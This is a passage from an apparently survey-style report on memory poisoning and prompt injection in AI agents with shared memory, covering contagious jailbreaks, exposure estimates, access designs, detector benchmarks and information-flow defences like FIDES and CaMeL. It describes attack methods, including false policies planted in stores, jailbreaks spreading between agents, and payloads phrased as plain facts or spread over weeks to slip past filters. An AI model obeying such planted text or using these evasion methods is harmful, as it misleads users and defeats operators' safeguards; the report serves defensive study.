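The researchers picked later tasks that were related to each convention and that the agent got right without it, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. But the conflicts are ordinary, and a larger group of users will have more of them.

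### Whether a small amount of contamination is safe

An operator could accept a few bad entries if they had no effect. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) reports finding no safe threshold, but its evidence is much narrower than that phrase suggests.

Liu studied biased records, with no attacker. An agent wrote four answers to each of 20 open questions, and a judge that favoured long answers chose one per question. The chosen answers went into a store that another agent used. Liu measured how much this agent's behaviour differed from that of an agent with an unbiased store, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

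With DeepSeek-Chat, the difference was 13.2 when the store kept all the information in the answers, and 2.0 when a language model summarised them. With two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 0, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A bias towards answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. It had seemed to spread in an earlier run, but Liu couldn't reproduce that result.

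The threshold claim rests on Liu's tests, in which 20% to 100% of the stored answers were biased. The effect was visible at 20%, the lowest share tested. For the authority bias, the threshold data appear to come from the run that didn't replicate. The remaining evidence is that a preference for long answers spread in one older model when 20% of its stored answers had that bias. This is almost no evidence about a store with one bad entry in a thousand.

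The share of bad entries in the whole store may also be a poor measure of risk. PoisonedRAG showed that five passages among 2.7 million can be enough for an attack. If a search returns five entries and one is bad, 20% of the entries the agent reads are bad, however large the store.

### Infectious jailbreaks

Bad content can also pass directly from one agent to another. *Agent Smith*, a 2024 paper by Gu, Zheng and colleagues, showed how a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, could spread from a single image through a population of agents. Lin and colleagues describe the experiment as a simulation of up to a million agents, all using the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5 and chatting in random pairs.

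The image can spread very fast. If every affected agent passes it to one unaffected agent in each round, the number of affected agents doubles each time. Starting from one agent, slightly more than a million (2²⁰) would be affected after 20 rounds. In practice, the spread would slow as affected agents increasingly met each other.

This can happen even when the agents don't share a memory. In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues studied one attacking agent that uses text to try to mislead a whole society of agents, each with its own memory. Lin and colleagues also describe an attack on email assistants in which each assistant that received a malicious prompt sent it on to its own contacts.

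The measurements from these simulations are now mainly of historical interest, because LLaVA-1.5 is an old model and a million identical agents chatting at random is an unusual setup. The mechanism still matters because the attacker had to reach only one agent.

### A rough estimate of exposure

A simple calculation shows how these risks grow with the number of users. Suppose 1,000 people contribute to a store, and each has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is malicious is

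1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose there is one attacker, who gets a poisoned entry into the store half the time. If it gets in, 10% of the other 999 users recall it, and it influences 25% of those who do. The average number of people affected is

999 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ 12.

These rates are illustrative. The average doesn't show that the write fails half the time, affecting nobody, and otherwise affects about 25 people.

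The calculation also counts only one chance for each user to encounter the poison. If the poison stays in the store, a user with a 2.5% chance of being influenced in each session (10% × 25%) has about a 40% chance of being influenced at least once over 20 sessions, if the sessions are independent. They probably aren't, because a user whose work is related to the poison may retrieve it every day, while other users may never retrieve it.

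The result depends even more on how recall changes as the store grows. The next table compares a fixed recall rate of 10% with one that falls in inverse proportion to the number of contributors, from 100% with 100 contributors to 1% with 10,000.

| Contributors | Chance of at least one attacker | People affected per attacker, recall fixed | People affected per attacker, recall falling |
|---|---|---|---|
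| 100 | 9.5% | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12 | 12 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 125 | 12 |

A tenfold larger store means ten times as many attackers. Each affects ten times as many people if recall stays fixed, but the same number as before if recall falls as the store grows.

Both patterns are plausible. In MemoryDojo, earlier harmless conversations lowered recall. But Wang and colleagues' trigger kept a poisoned entry at the top of most searches among 7,000 others. A system like Federation over Text sends its library to everyone, so recall wouldn't fall with size. At 100% recall, one attacker among 1,000 contributors would affect about 125 people.

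The 0.1% figure may be the least reliable part of the estimate. It is based on treating contributors as a random sample of a mostly honest population, but attackers choose which memory stores to target. A memory store that influences the purchases of thousands of people will attract people with something to sell, and one person can open many accounts. Employees of a company are fewer and easier to identify, so the proportion of attackers among them may be much lower.

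A store can be poisoned even if none of its contributors are malicious, because their agents read emails and web pages written by strangers. The risk then depends on how many agents both read untrusted text and can write to the store, which could easily be all of them.

The harm also depends on how serious each error is, not only on how many people it affects. A wrong recommendation may do little damage, but the harm from a single payment to the wrong account could outweigh the benefit of several points of extra accuracy for everyone. An operator might reasonably share advice on how to use a website but keep payment details out of the shared memory.

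### Who may read and who may write

An operator can also choose a middle option between one shared store and complete separation. None of the studies here compares the main options under the same attack. *Always-On Agents*, which classified 435 works, found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it.

With **private stores**, each user's agent reads and writes only that user's entries. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which a shared search returned other users' entries. Splitting the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result could stop this. Keeping stores private loses all the gains from sharing, and an agent can still save poisoned text from an email that its own user receives.

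The separation also has to extend to the model's input. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examined a system in which one model call chose the actions of two robots. An injection in only one robot's observations also affected the other robot in three of five runs, though five runs are too few for a precise rate. Giving each robot its own call stopped this spread, even though both calls still had access to a shared task list and memory. Separate calls didn't protect the robot that received the injection.

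**Groups with access rights.** Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, gives different users and agents different access. According to Lin and colleagues, it represents permissions as a graph that links users and agents to the resources they may use, and these links can change over time. For example, if someone leaves a project, the system can remove that person's access to the project's notes.

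Dividing users into groups limits how many people one entry can reach. If the 1,000 contributors work in groups of 20, one attacker can reach 19 people instead of 999. At the same rates as before, the average number affected falls from 12 to 0.24. Recall would probably be higher in a small group whose members work on similar things, but even if everyone recalled the entry, the average would be only 2.4. A person who belongs to several groups could still spread poisoned entries between them, and when membership changes, someone has to decide what to do with entries that former members wrote.

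A shared store can let everyone read it but only a few editors change it. With ten editors and the same 0.1% chance for each, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 1%, compared with 63% when every user can write. But an entry from a malicious editor reaches as many people as before, and readers may trust it more. The restriction also gives little protection if the editors' agents can publish whatever they save from outside text. To prevent that, a person would have to approve each entry, or the agents that publish would have to work only from trusted material.

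Restricting who can write to shared memory also loses much of the benefit of sharing. ShareMem helped most when one user's agent had experience that another's lacked, and ten editors are unlikely to have experience with everything that 1,000 users do.

**Sharing after review.** Anyone can propose an entry, and the system keeps it private until a person or program approves it. Lin and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. VerificAgent has people check candidate memories and then freezes the approved set. MAPLE-Guard checks an entry again when it moves from private to shared memory. In Zep Agent Skills, the receiving part of the system decides whether its own users may run a skill, even if the skill has worked elsewhere. It also removes a skill from search if someone deletes a record the skill depends on, until the skill is repaired.

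If the attacker gets only one try, a review that catches 90% of poisoned entries would cut the average number affected from 12 to slightly more than one. But an attacker who can submit ten different versions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent, so limiting repeated submissions matters almost as much as the accuracy of the review.

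The small stores in ShareMem and Federation over Text make human review more realistic. But both systems keep editing their entries, and each edit would need a new review because unreviewed edits could gradually change the content of an approved entry.

### Privacy and protection against poison

Privacy controls determine who can see an entry, while protection against poison depends on whether anyone should believe or follow it. Lin and colleagues define separate requirements for reading and writing. Let *S* be the store and *R* its retrieval function, as before, and let scope(*m*) be the set of users who may see entry *m*. The reading requirement is that, for every user *u* and request *x*,

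*R*(*S*, *u*, *x*) ⊆ {*m* ∈ *S* : *u* ∈ scope(*m*)}.

A search returns only entries that the user is allowed to see. Every entry must have an authenticated source that had permission to write it.

A store can meet both requirements and still contain poison. For example, an employee's agent might read a false company policy in an email and save it to the team's store. The entry would pass both checks because the agent had permission to write there and only team members can see it. Lin and colleagues therefore say that before acting on a stored value, an agent should also check the value's factual basis and whether the agent has permission to act.

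*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) describes a control that protects only privacy. Several agents share memories about one user, and central software lets each agent see only the memories that agent wrote and those labelled "shared". It treats a memory with a missing or malformed label as private. In 450 trials with private memories, no agent saw another agent's memories.

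Lum and Zhang state that this guarantee covers visibility but not integrity. If an agent saves a poisoned note and labels it "shared", the software correctly delivers it to all the others. The guarantee also depends on identifying the right user. During development, the system sometimes mixed up users when it used the agent's identifier instead of the user's.

Restricting writing to editors can keep poison out, but everyone can still read whatever the editors publish, including any private details they failed to remove.

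| Design | Privacy between users | Poison from another user | Poison from outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private stores | Strong, if the system identifies users correctly | Blocked, unless agents exchange messages | Can still affect the user whose agent saved it |
| Groups with access rights | Limits readers to the group | Limits harm to the group | Limits harm to the group |
| Shared reading, restricted writing | None for published entries | Depends on the editors | Depends on whether editors' agents can publish it |
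| Sharing after review | Depends on whether the review looks for private details | Depends on whether the review can recognise false entries | Depends on the same review |

Some measures may limit both leaks and poisoning. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents few or hierarchical connections, to limit leaks of private information from one agent's memory to another. Fewer connections would probably slow the spread of poison too, but the study measured only leaks.

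Other measures protect users' privacy but make shared insights harder to check. Federation over Text keeps the original tasks on each user's side. When Yao and colleagues tried to reconstruct the tasks from the shared descriptions, the overlap with the originals was low (a score below 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match), and they recovered no personal information. But a reviewer needs the withheld details to judge whether an insight is true or when it applies.

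One compromise would be for a reviewer inside each user's private area to check the proposed lesson against the original record before the lesson is shared. The reviewer could judge the evidence without showing it to other users. This works only if recipients trust the reviewer, and they have no reason to if a malicious contributor controls it.

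## Screening text before it is stored or used

Software can review proposed memories instead of a person. It can check text when the text arrives, just before the agent saves an entry, or when the memory system retrieves one. Each check can use only the information available at that point, which limits what it can catch.

### Three places for a check

Screening text when it arrives can cover the complete web page, email or tool result, including any hidden text, while the software can still identify its source. But at that point there is no way to know which sentence the agent will save, or what a user will ask for weeks later.

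A check made when the agent writes to memory can compare the proposed entry with existing memories and with rules on what that agent may store. Dash and colleagues think defences belong at this point. They argue that a false network policy looks genuine when it arrives and stands out only when compared with what the agent has permission to store and do. The drawback is that the model may already have reworded the text, so the software has to pass on a record of where the text came from. In the study of reasoning caches, a detector flagged only about 1% of the retained responses because they no longer contained the misleading reasoning.

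A check at retrieval can also use the user's request and the other entries that the search returned. For example, it might flag a memory about payments when the request is to book a meeting. It can also catch poison that entered the store before anyone installed a filter. But it has to run for every request, which makes the user wait. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes estimating how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour, instead of looking for suspicious wording. That probably means running the model again with some memories left out, which would take a lot of computation for a system that retrieves 20 at a time.

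One check is a trained classifier, a small model that has learned from labelled examples to tell malicious text from harmless text. Another is an LLM judge, a general model instructed to look for an attack. A sanitiser deletes whatever resembles an instruction and passes on the rest, so a mistake may remove only a sentence. Trust scores combine several signs into a number, and the software rejects entries below a threshold. Metadata analysis examines who wrote each entry and when, rather than the wording.

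### Four prompt-injection defences

Dash and colleagues tested whether existing defences against prompt injection also detect memory poisoning. They chose a classifier (PIGuard), an LLM judge (PromptArmor) and two sanitisers (DataFilter and CommandSans). The underlying models range from 86 million parameters (PIGuard) to 70 billion (PromptArmor). The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning.

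In the table, the detection rate is the share of poisoned texts that a defence flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flagged. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Detected, all | Detected, strong-signal | Detected, weak-signal | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
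| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

PromptArmor did best, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal payloads, which read like ordinary facts or records. DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as poison. CommandSans caught about half the poison but also flagged nearly half the harmless text, which would make a memory system almost unusable.

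After retraining, PromptArmor got slightly worse, while CommandSans produced far fewer false alarms. PIGuard detected weak-signal payloads two and a half times as often but also produced more false alarms. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement in detection, which is a fairer description of PromptArmor than of the other two. All three still missed more than half of the weak-signal payloads. Since the models differ greatly in size and design, this supports the researchers' view that the problem lies in the text rather than in a particular detector.

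PromptArmor's overall detection rate of 67.67% also depends on the mix of attacks. That rate matches a test set with three strong-signal cases for every two weak-signal ones. If an attacker used only weak-signal payloads like these, PromptArmor would detect 42.5% of them.

### How many flagged entries are poisoned

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless entries usually far outnumber poisoned ones. Let *p* be the share of entries that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of flagged entries that are really poisoned is

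*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 100,000 entries arrive and 100 of them are poisoned. At PromptArmor's rates, the filter flags about 68 of the poisoned entries and misses the other 32. It also flags about 999 of the 99,900 harmless entries, so only about 6% of the 1,067 flagged entries are poisoned.

| Defence | Poisoned entries flagged | Harmless entries flagged | Share of flagged entries that are poisoned |
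|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68 | 999 | 6.3% |
| PromptArmor, weak-signal poison only | 43 | 999 | 4.1% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61 | 8,661 | 0.7% |
| CommandSans, original | 52 | 44,955 | 0.1% |

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged entries. If the software discards them, the agent loses 1% of its harmless memories, which many operators would accept. If a person reviews them, about 15 of every 16 entries that person sees will be false alarms, and the reviewer may come to expect this and approve real poison without much thought.

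The 6% figure is uncertain. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the researchers used about 300 poisoned and 300 harmless texts. PromptArmor's 1% would then be three false alarms. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%, so the share of flagged entries that are poisoned could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%. A company's own emails might also produce more false alarms than the harmless texts in a benchmark. An operator should measure the false alarm rate on its own data before deciding what to do with flagged entries.

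### Why a plausible falsehood gets through

The false network rule described earlier, that staff must re-enter their passwords at a certain address, contains no command for an injection detector to find. The same sentence would be true at another company that does use that address. A detector that checks only the sentence must give the same result at both companies, so it will be wrong at one of them.

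PromptArmor flagged 42.5% of the weak-signal payloads in MPBench and 1% of harmless texts. A detector that read only the text would flag both equally often if they looked exactly alike, so the payloads must differ from harmless text in some way. An odd-looking web address or a mention of passwords may be enough for detection, but a more careful attacker could avoid such clues.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, show that detection can depend heavily on an attack's wording. They wrote each attack in two versions, a directive one that used the language of authority and a descriptive one that stated a false fact or made a polite request. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, PromptArmor detected 85% of the directive payloads but only 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter detected none of either kind.

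To recognise a false fact, a check needs information from outside the text, such as its source, a trusted record or a rule about what the agent may store. A vote among sources, as in RobustRAG, rarely helps with memories because a memory often has only one source.

### A policy at the write and a screen at retrieval

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that uses information about the text's source. They tested it on a simulated office assistant that receives emails and calendar invitations. For example, an outsider might send an email claiming that a colleague has a new address, so that the assistant later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

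The tests covered 16 attack scenarios, five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, the assistant stored the poison in about 98% of cases. The average activation rate, which measures how often the poison then changed the assistant's behaviour, was about 60%.

AM-Sentry offers three policies for deciding what to save. The simplest has an LLM judge whether an entry is likely to be useful later. It stopped few poisoned entries. About 97% got through with GPT-5.4-mini, about 80% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This isn't surprising, because a false entry, such as a colleague's new address, would be useful if it were true.

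The scoring policy asks the LLM for four numbers between 0 and 1: how useful the entry is (*u*), how reliable (*r*), how identifiable its origin is (*o*), and how close it is to an instruction (*t*). The software then computes

*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* and *V* = *t*(1 − *o*),

and saves the entry if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. The suggested value of *t* is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact.

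If the false address comes from an untrusted account, the suggested value of *o* is 0.2, so *V* = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, far below the limit. If the judge rates the address as essential but gives it no credit for reliability, *U* = 0.6, and the assistant saves it. For a plain fact, *V* is always 0, whatever the source. The formula can therefore reject a stranger's instruction as dangerous, but not a stranger's false fact. This probably explains why the policy did little better than asking about usefulness alone. With GPT-5.4-mini, at least 71% of the poisoned entries still got through with every memory system, and with Gemini 70% to 84% did.

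The checklist policy is much stricter. An LLM first judges whether the entry could do harm, for instance by redirecting messages or leaking information, and any entry that scores badly is rejected. An entry that passes gets a combined score for six other things, such as how sensitive its content is, how trustworthy its source is, and whether it contradicts existing memories. A second LLM then checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This policy let through an average of 15% of the poisoned entries with the three stronger models but 77% with Llama-3.1-8B, so it depends on a capable judge.

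The checklist works because it is based on what would happen if the assistant used the entry. The same test may also reject a genuine change of address, since that redirects messages too. A company could let the assistant save such changes only after confirming them with the colleague.

AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval. An LLM removes those that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions from an untrusted source, make claims that can't be verified, or contradict trusted information. With both the checklist and this screen, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with each of the stronger models, and 20% succeeded with Llama.

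The screen clearly helped where the policy was weak, as with Llama, but its contribution is less certain for the stronger models. If 15% of poisoned entries get into the store and about 60% of those change what the assistant does, roughly 9% of attacks would succeed without any screen.

Screening seems to make assistants only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues gave each assistant a simulated week of messages, including changed deadlines and new contact details, then tested its memory and had it carry out tasks. For the memory system A-MEM, the similarity between its answers and the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models, on a scale from 0 to 1. It chose the right tools about as often as it did without screening. The decline was larger with Llama because it rejected many legitimate entries even when the policy covered only usefulness.

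However, the test covered only five simulated days, and a wrongly rejected memory might not matter until months later. The researchers also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and used attackers who didn't know about the defence. The result still favours checking for consequences over searching for commands, as long as the judge is a strong model.

### Trust scores

Sunil and colleagues, who attacked a health-record agent, also tested a defence based on trust scores. A guard model rates each proposed entry on whether its code is safe, whether it is relevant and whether its answer is correct. The software then checks for known dangerous patterns, such as a request to use one patient's number in place of another's, and adjusts the rating accordingly. Only entries with a high enough score enter the memory. The score then declines with age, and the agent ignores any entry whose score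 has fallen too low.

The researchers sent 101 poisoned queries to each of two agents. In each case, the same model served as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory filter rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones, which kept out the poison but left the agent with no memory.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 entries for storage, and 54 of those 82 (about two thirds) were poisoned. Every accepted entry had the maximum score of 1.0, and no rejected entry scored above 0.4.

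Calibrating the threshold more carefully, as Sunil and colleagues recommend, wouldn't have helped in either test. With Gemini, any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 gives the same result, because there were no scores in between. With GPT-4o-mini, a lower threshold would have admitted entries, but all of them had low scores that didn't clearly separate the good from the bad. The scores themselves were at fault, since the guard assigned high confidence to entries that offered a plausible reason for using the wrong patient's records.

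The filter could also compare the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset, which a real filter couldn't do, and it still accepted the poison. Both models are old, and a newer guard might judge better, but a model's confidence in an entry is poor evidence that the entry is safe. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a claim such as a changed patient number against a database that the agent can't alter, which seems better.

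### Looking for entries that arrive together

An attacker who controls several accounts may add many entries that support each other. Each may look harmless, but the group can have unusual metadata. When the agent retrieves a batch of memories, *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks whether the entries come from the same writers, arrived in a short burst, or came from similar contexts. This check doesn't use an LLM, so it takes little compute. *MemShield* flags batches with clearly suspicious metadata, sends borderline ones to an LLM judge, and lets clean ones through.

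Deshmukh and Das tested 12 attacks with four models, three retrievers and four datasets. Judging entries one at a time worked badly, with Mistral-7B detecting none of the poison and Llama-3.1-70B detecting 31%. The metadata check detected at least 93% in both cases. Across all combinations, the full system raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100% and made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge.

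The system also limits false alarms by a statistical method called split-conformal prediction. The operator runs the judge on *N* batches known to be clean and sets the threshold so that a chosen share α of clean batches would exceed it. If later clean batches resemble these, the chance of a false alarm on a new one is at most

α + 1/(*N* + 1),

or about 8.2% in these tests. This is a guarantee that an ordinary detector lacks, but 8.2% is a lot when attacks are rare. If 1 batch in 1,000 were poisoned, the system caught all of them, and false alarms reached the limit, only about 1% of flagged batches would be poisoned. The actual rate may be lower.

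MemShield targets coordinated attacks, but many of the attacks described earlier need only one email or entry, which leaves no burst or overlapping writers to detect. A patient attacker could also avoid a burst by spreading entries over several weeks. Legitimate activity, such as a company importing its new travel policy, may also look coordinated. Metadata analysis therefore seems most useful for large shared stores, where attackers need many entries to outweigh everyone else's.

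### Attacks that develop over several sessions

A check that examines one step at a time can miss an attack whose steps all look normal. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The four kinds were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, slow drift and backdoors that wait for a trigger.

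Tests of single steps could miss slow drift and backdoors until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks also made the agent's behaviour look worse, then better, before they succeeded. A security team seeing the improvement might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. The article gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how common this is. But the sleeper attacks that Pulipaka and colleagues tested also stay dormant until a relevant conversation, which supports the point that an attack's effects can appear late.

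Software can look for memory poisoning by examining the order of an agent's actions. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studies agents that look up stored facts, such as where to send an email, through a visible tool call. To succeed against such an agent, an attack must make it recall a fact and then send an email. Monitoring software can detect that sequence without judging whether the fact is true.

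This wouldn't work for an agent such as HERMES, which loads its memory automatically, because there is no tool call to observe. An agent that often looks up a genuine address before sending mail might also set off many false alarms. Still, the software can use the sequence to detect when a stored fact is about to affect something outside the agent, which is a good time to ask the user for confirmation.

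### Reasoning before acting

The model that reads a suspicious text can also reject it, but whether it does may depend on how much it reasons first. In November 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Too Fast to Doubt?* using fast decision models, which choose an action and give a confidence level without writing out any reasoning. Developers use these models to operate web browsers quickly.

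The researchers made 1,440 simple web pages, each with some numbers, a question about them, and buttons for the possible answers. A comment by an outsider either stated a false answer or misstated what the numbers meant. Without the false comments, four decision models answered an average of 91.0% of the questions correctly. But on average, at least one of the two false comments led the model to the attacker's answer in 81.2% of tasks.

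Rejecting answers with low confidence didn't solve the problem because the model, Jev 1.13, was often confident in its errors, as with the health-record agent's trust scores. When the false answer misled Jev 1.13 on a task it could otherwise do, its confidence in the wrong choice was 80% or more in three quarters of cases.

Li and colleagues then told the models to ignore all outside information. Attack success against Jev 1.13 fell from 62% to 10%, with little loss of accuracy on clean pages. Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model, still gave the attacker's answer in 42% of cases.

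Telling the models to treat outside information cautiously made false answers less successful against all four models, but it made false accounts of the numbers more successful against three of them. For Jev 1.13, the success rate of these false accounts rose from 61% to 67%. Dahal and Xiong found a similar problem in document search, where a warning about unreliable evidence made models endorse more false claims.

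Brief reasoning worked better. Luna Decisions and the ordinary chat model GPT-6 Luna share the same base model, so Li and colleagues compared them on 48 of the tasks, each with both kinds of false comment. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to be cautious | Average response time when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 61% | 51% | 0.29 seconds |
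| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | 35% | 20% | not compared here |
| GPT-6 Luna, brief reasoning | 17% | 4% | 1.94 seconds |

With brief reasoning, the model averaged fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning per response. The paper's main result, a rise in correct answers under attack from 38.54% to 95.83%, compares the first row with the last, but more than half of that difference comes from switching from the decision model to the chat model. The fall in the attack success rate from 20% to 4%, or from 19 successful attacks to four, is a fairer measure of the effect of reasoning alone. That is still a large effect for so little extra text, though the sample is small.

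These tasks are easier to defend than most uses of memory. The correct numbers were on the page, so a model that checked them could see that the comment was wrong. When an agent retrieves a false memory, there may be nothing to compare it with, and reasoning can then catch the claim only if it is implausible. Keeping the original emails or user messages gives the model something to check the memory against.

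Telling an agent to ignore outside text works only if it can do its task without that text. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise a forum discussion, which can't ignore the comments because it needs them for the summary. The same is true of an assistant that answers questions about a user's email, and of any agent that needs its memory. Such an agent could still ignore instructions in the text, but it needs the facts, which the attacker may have changed.

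### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attackers who knew nothing about the defence. MPBench creates its attacks by filling in fixed templates, and Torres and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. A real attacker can learn how a published filter works and avoid what it detects.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although success rates in most of the original tests were near zero. The study didn't cover memory systems, but Wang and colleagues' attack and the tuned poison in MemoryDojo showed that poison also works better when it is tailored to a memory system. A defence that learns from attacks can keep up with new ones, but attackers can exploit the learning itself, as Noor and Jiang did with SED.

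Using several checks in a row makes an attack harder, but the benefit is smaller if the checks share a weakness. Suppose two filters each miss 15% of poisoned entries. If their mistakes were independent, only about 2% of poisoned entries would get past both. If both are LLM judges that read the same text, an entry that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the combined miss rate could be close to 15%. Adding a different kind of check, such as a comparison with a trusted database, should help more than adding another judge. A fair test of the combination would use attackers who know about every check, and would count harmless entries rejected as well as attacks stopped.

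## Limiting what untrusted text can do

Filters miss some poison, especially when it reads like an ordinary fact. Other defences restrict what the poison that gets through can affect. They follow an integrity rule from computer security, which Kenneth Biba formalised in 1977, that low-trust data must not alter high-trust data. Under one version of the rule, a program that has read a file from the internet may write to a scratch folder but not to the system settings. The rule depends only on where the data came from, so nobody has to recognise an attack to apply it.

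### The lowest trust wins

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this rule to agents. In the simplest version, every piece of data carries one of two labels, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the software derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U.

Software can't reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so it counts everything in the context window as an input. A summary of nine messages from the user and one from a stranger is therefore untrusted. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) likewise treats a model's output as trusted only if it comes solely from trusted data.

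The rule stops an ordinary agent from doing most useful work. Once the agent opens an email, its whole context is untrusted, and the software must block any consequential action after that. When Costa and colleagues enforced such policies on an ordinary agent, its completion rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%.

### A planner that doesn't read the emails

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern as a way around this. One model, the planner, can use tools but receives only trusted text. Another, the reader, handles untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes the reader's output along in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

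Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. In the version that Costa and colleagues describe, this happens as follows:

1. The planner reads the request and writes a tool call to fetch three emails.
2. The software runs the call, stores the emails in a variable and labels their text untrusted.
3. The planner asks the reader to summarise that variable.
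4. The software stores the summary in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
5. The planner writes a call that sends the second variable to the colleague. The software checks this call against a policy before running it. The decision to send and the recipient must both be trusted, but the message text may be untrusted.

If an email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it, but it has no way to send anything. It can still write a bad summary, and Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the summary empty. The pattern protects the agent's choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the information it passes on is accurate.

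CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this pattern. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, explains that an injection can't send instructions back to the planner and can only change the value of a variable. A policy can limit the damage from a changed value, for example by forbidding the agent to email private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

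FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time and lets the planner open a variable when it needs to. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL. But opening a variable makes the planner's context untrusted, and the policies then block most consequential actions, so the planner has to avoid opening variables unnecessarily.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

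| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Of the attacks tested, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies, and none succeeded against FIDES with policies. When the policies were turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planner could open an untrusted variable and continue working. Hiding text from the planner therefore stopped most of the attacks, but the policies were needed to stop the rest.

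The added security lowered the average completion rate from 84% for the undefended agent to 50% for FIDES. A better planner, OpenAI's o1 model, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The researchers also gave FIDES ideal labels by marking as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. An operator has no list of the fields that attacks will use, and an attacker could exploit any field that the operator wrongly trusts.

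Accounts of CaMeL's original results differ in emphasis. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion by up to 30%.

CaMeL lowers task completion less for newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested teams of agents on 112 professional tasks. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add the exact format of each tool's output to its description, because a planner that writes its program in advance can't inspect the output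 to learn its format.

Long tasks are harder to plan in advance. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that an agent writing software has to inspect the results of each step and keep changing its strategy. The interpreter also has problems. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), even a restricted form of Python has features, such as exceptions, that make it hard to prove where information can flow.

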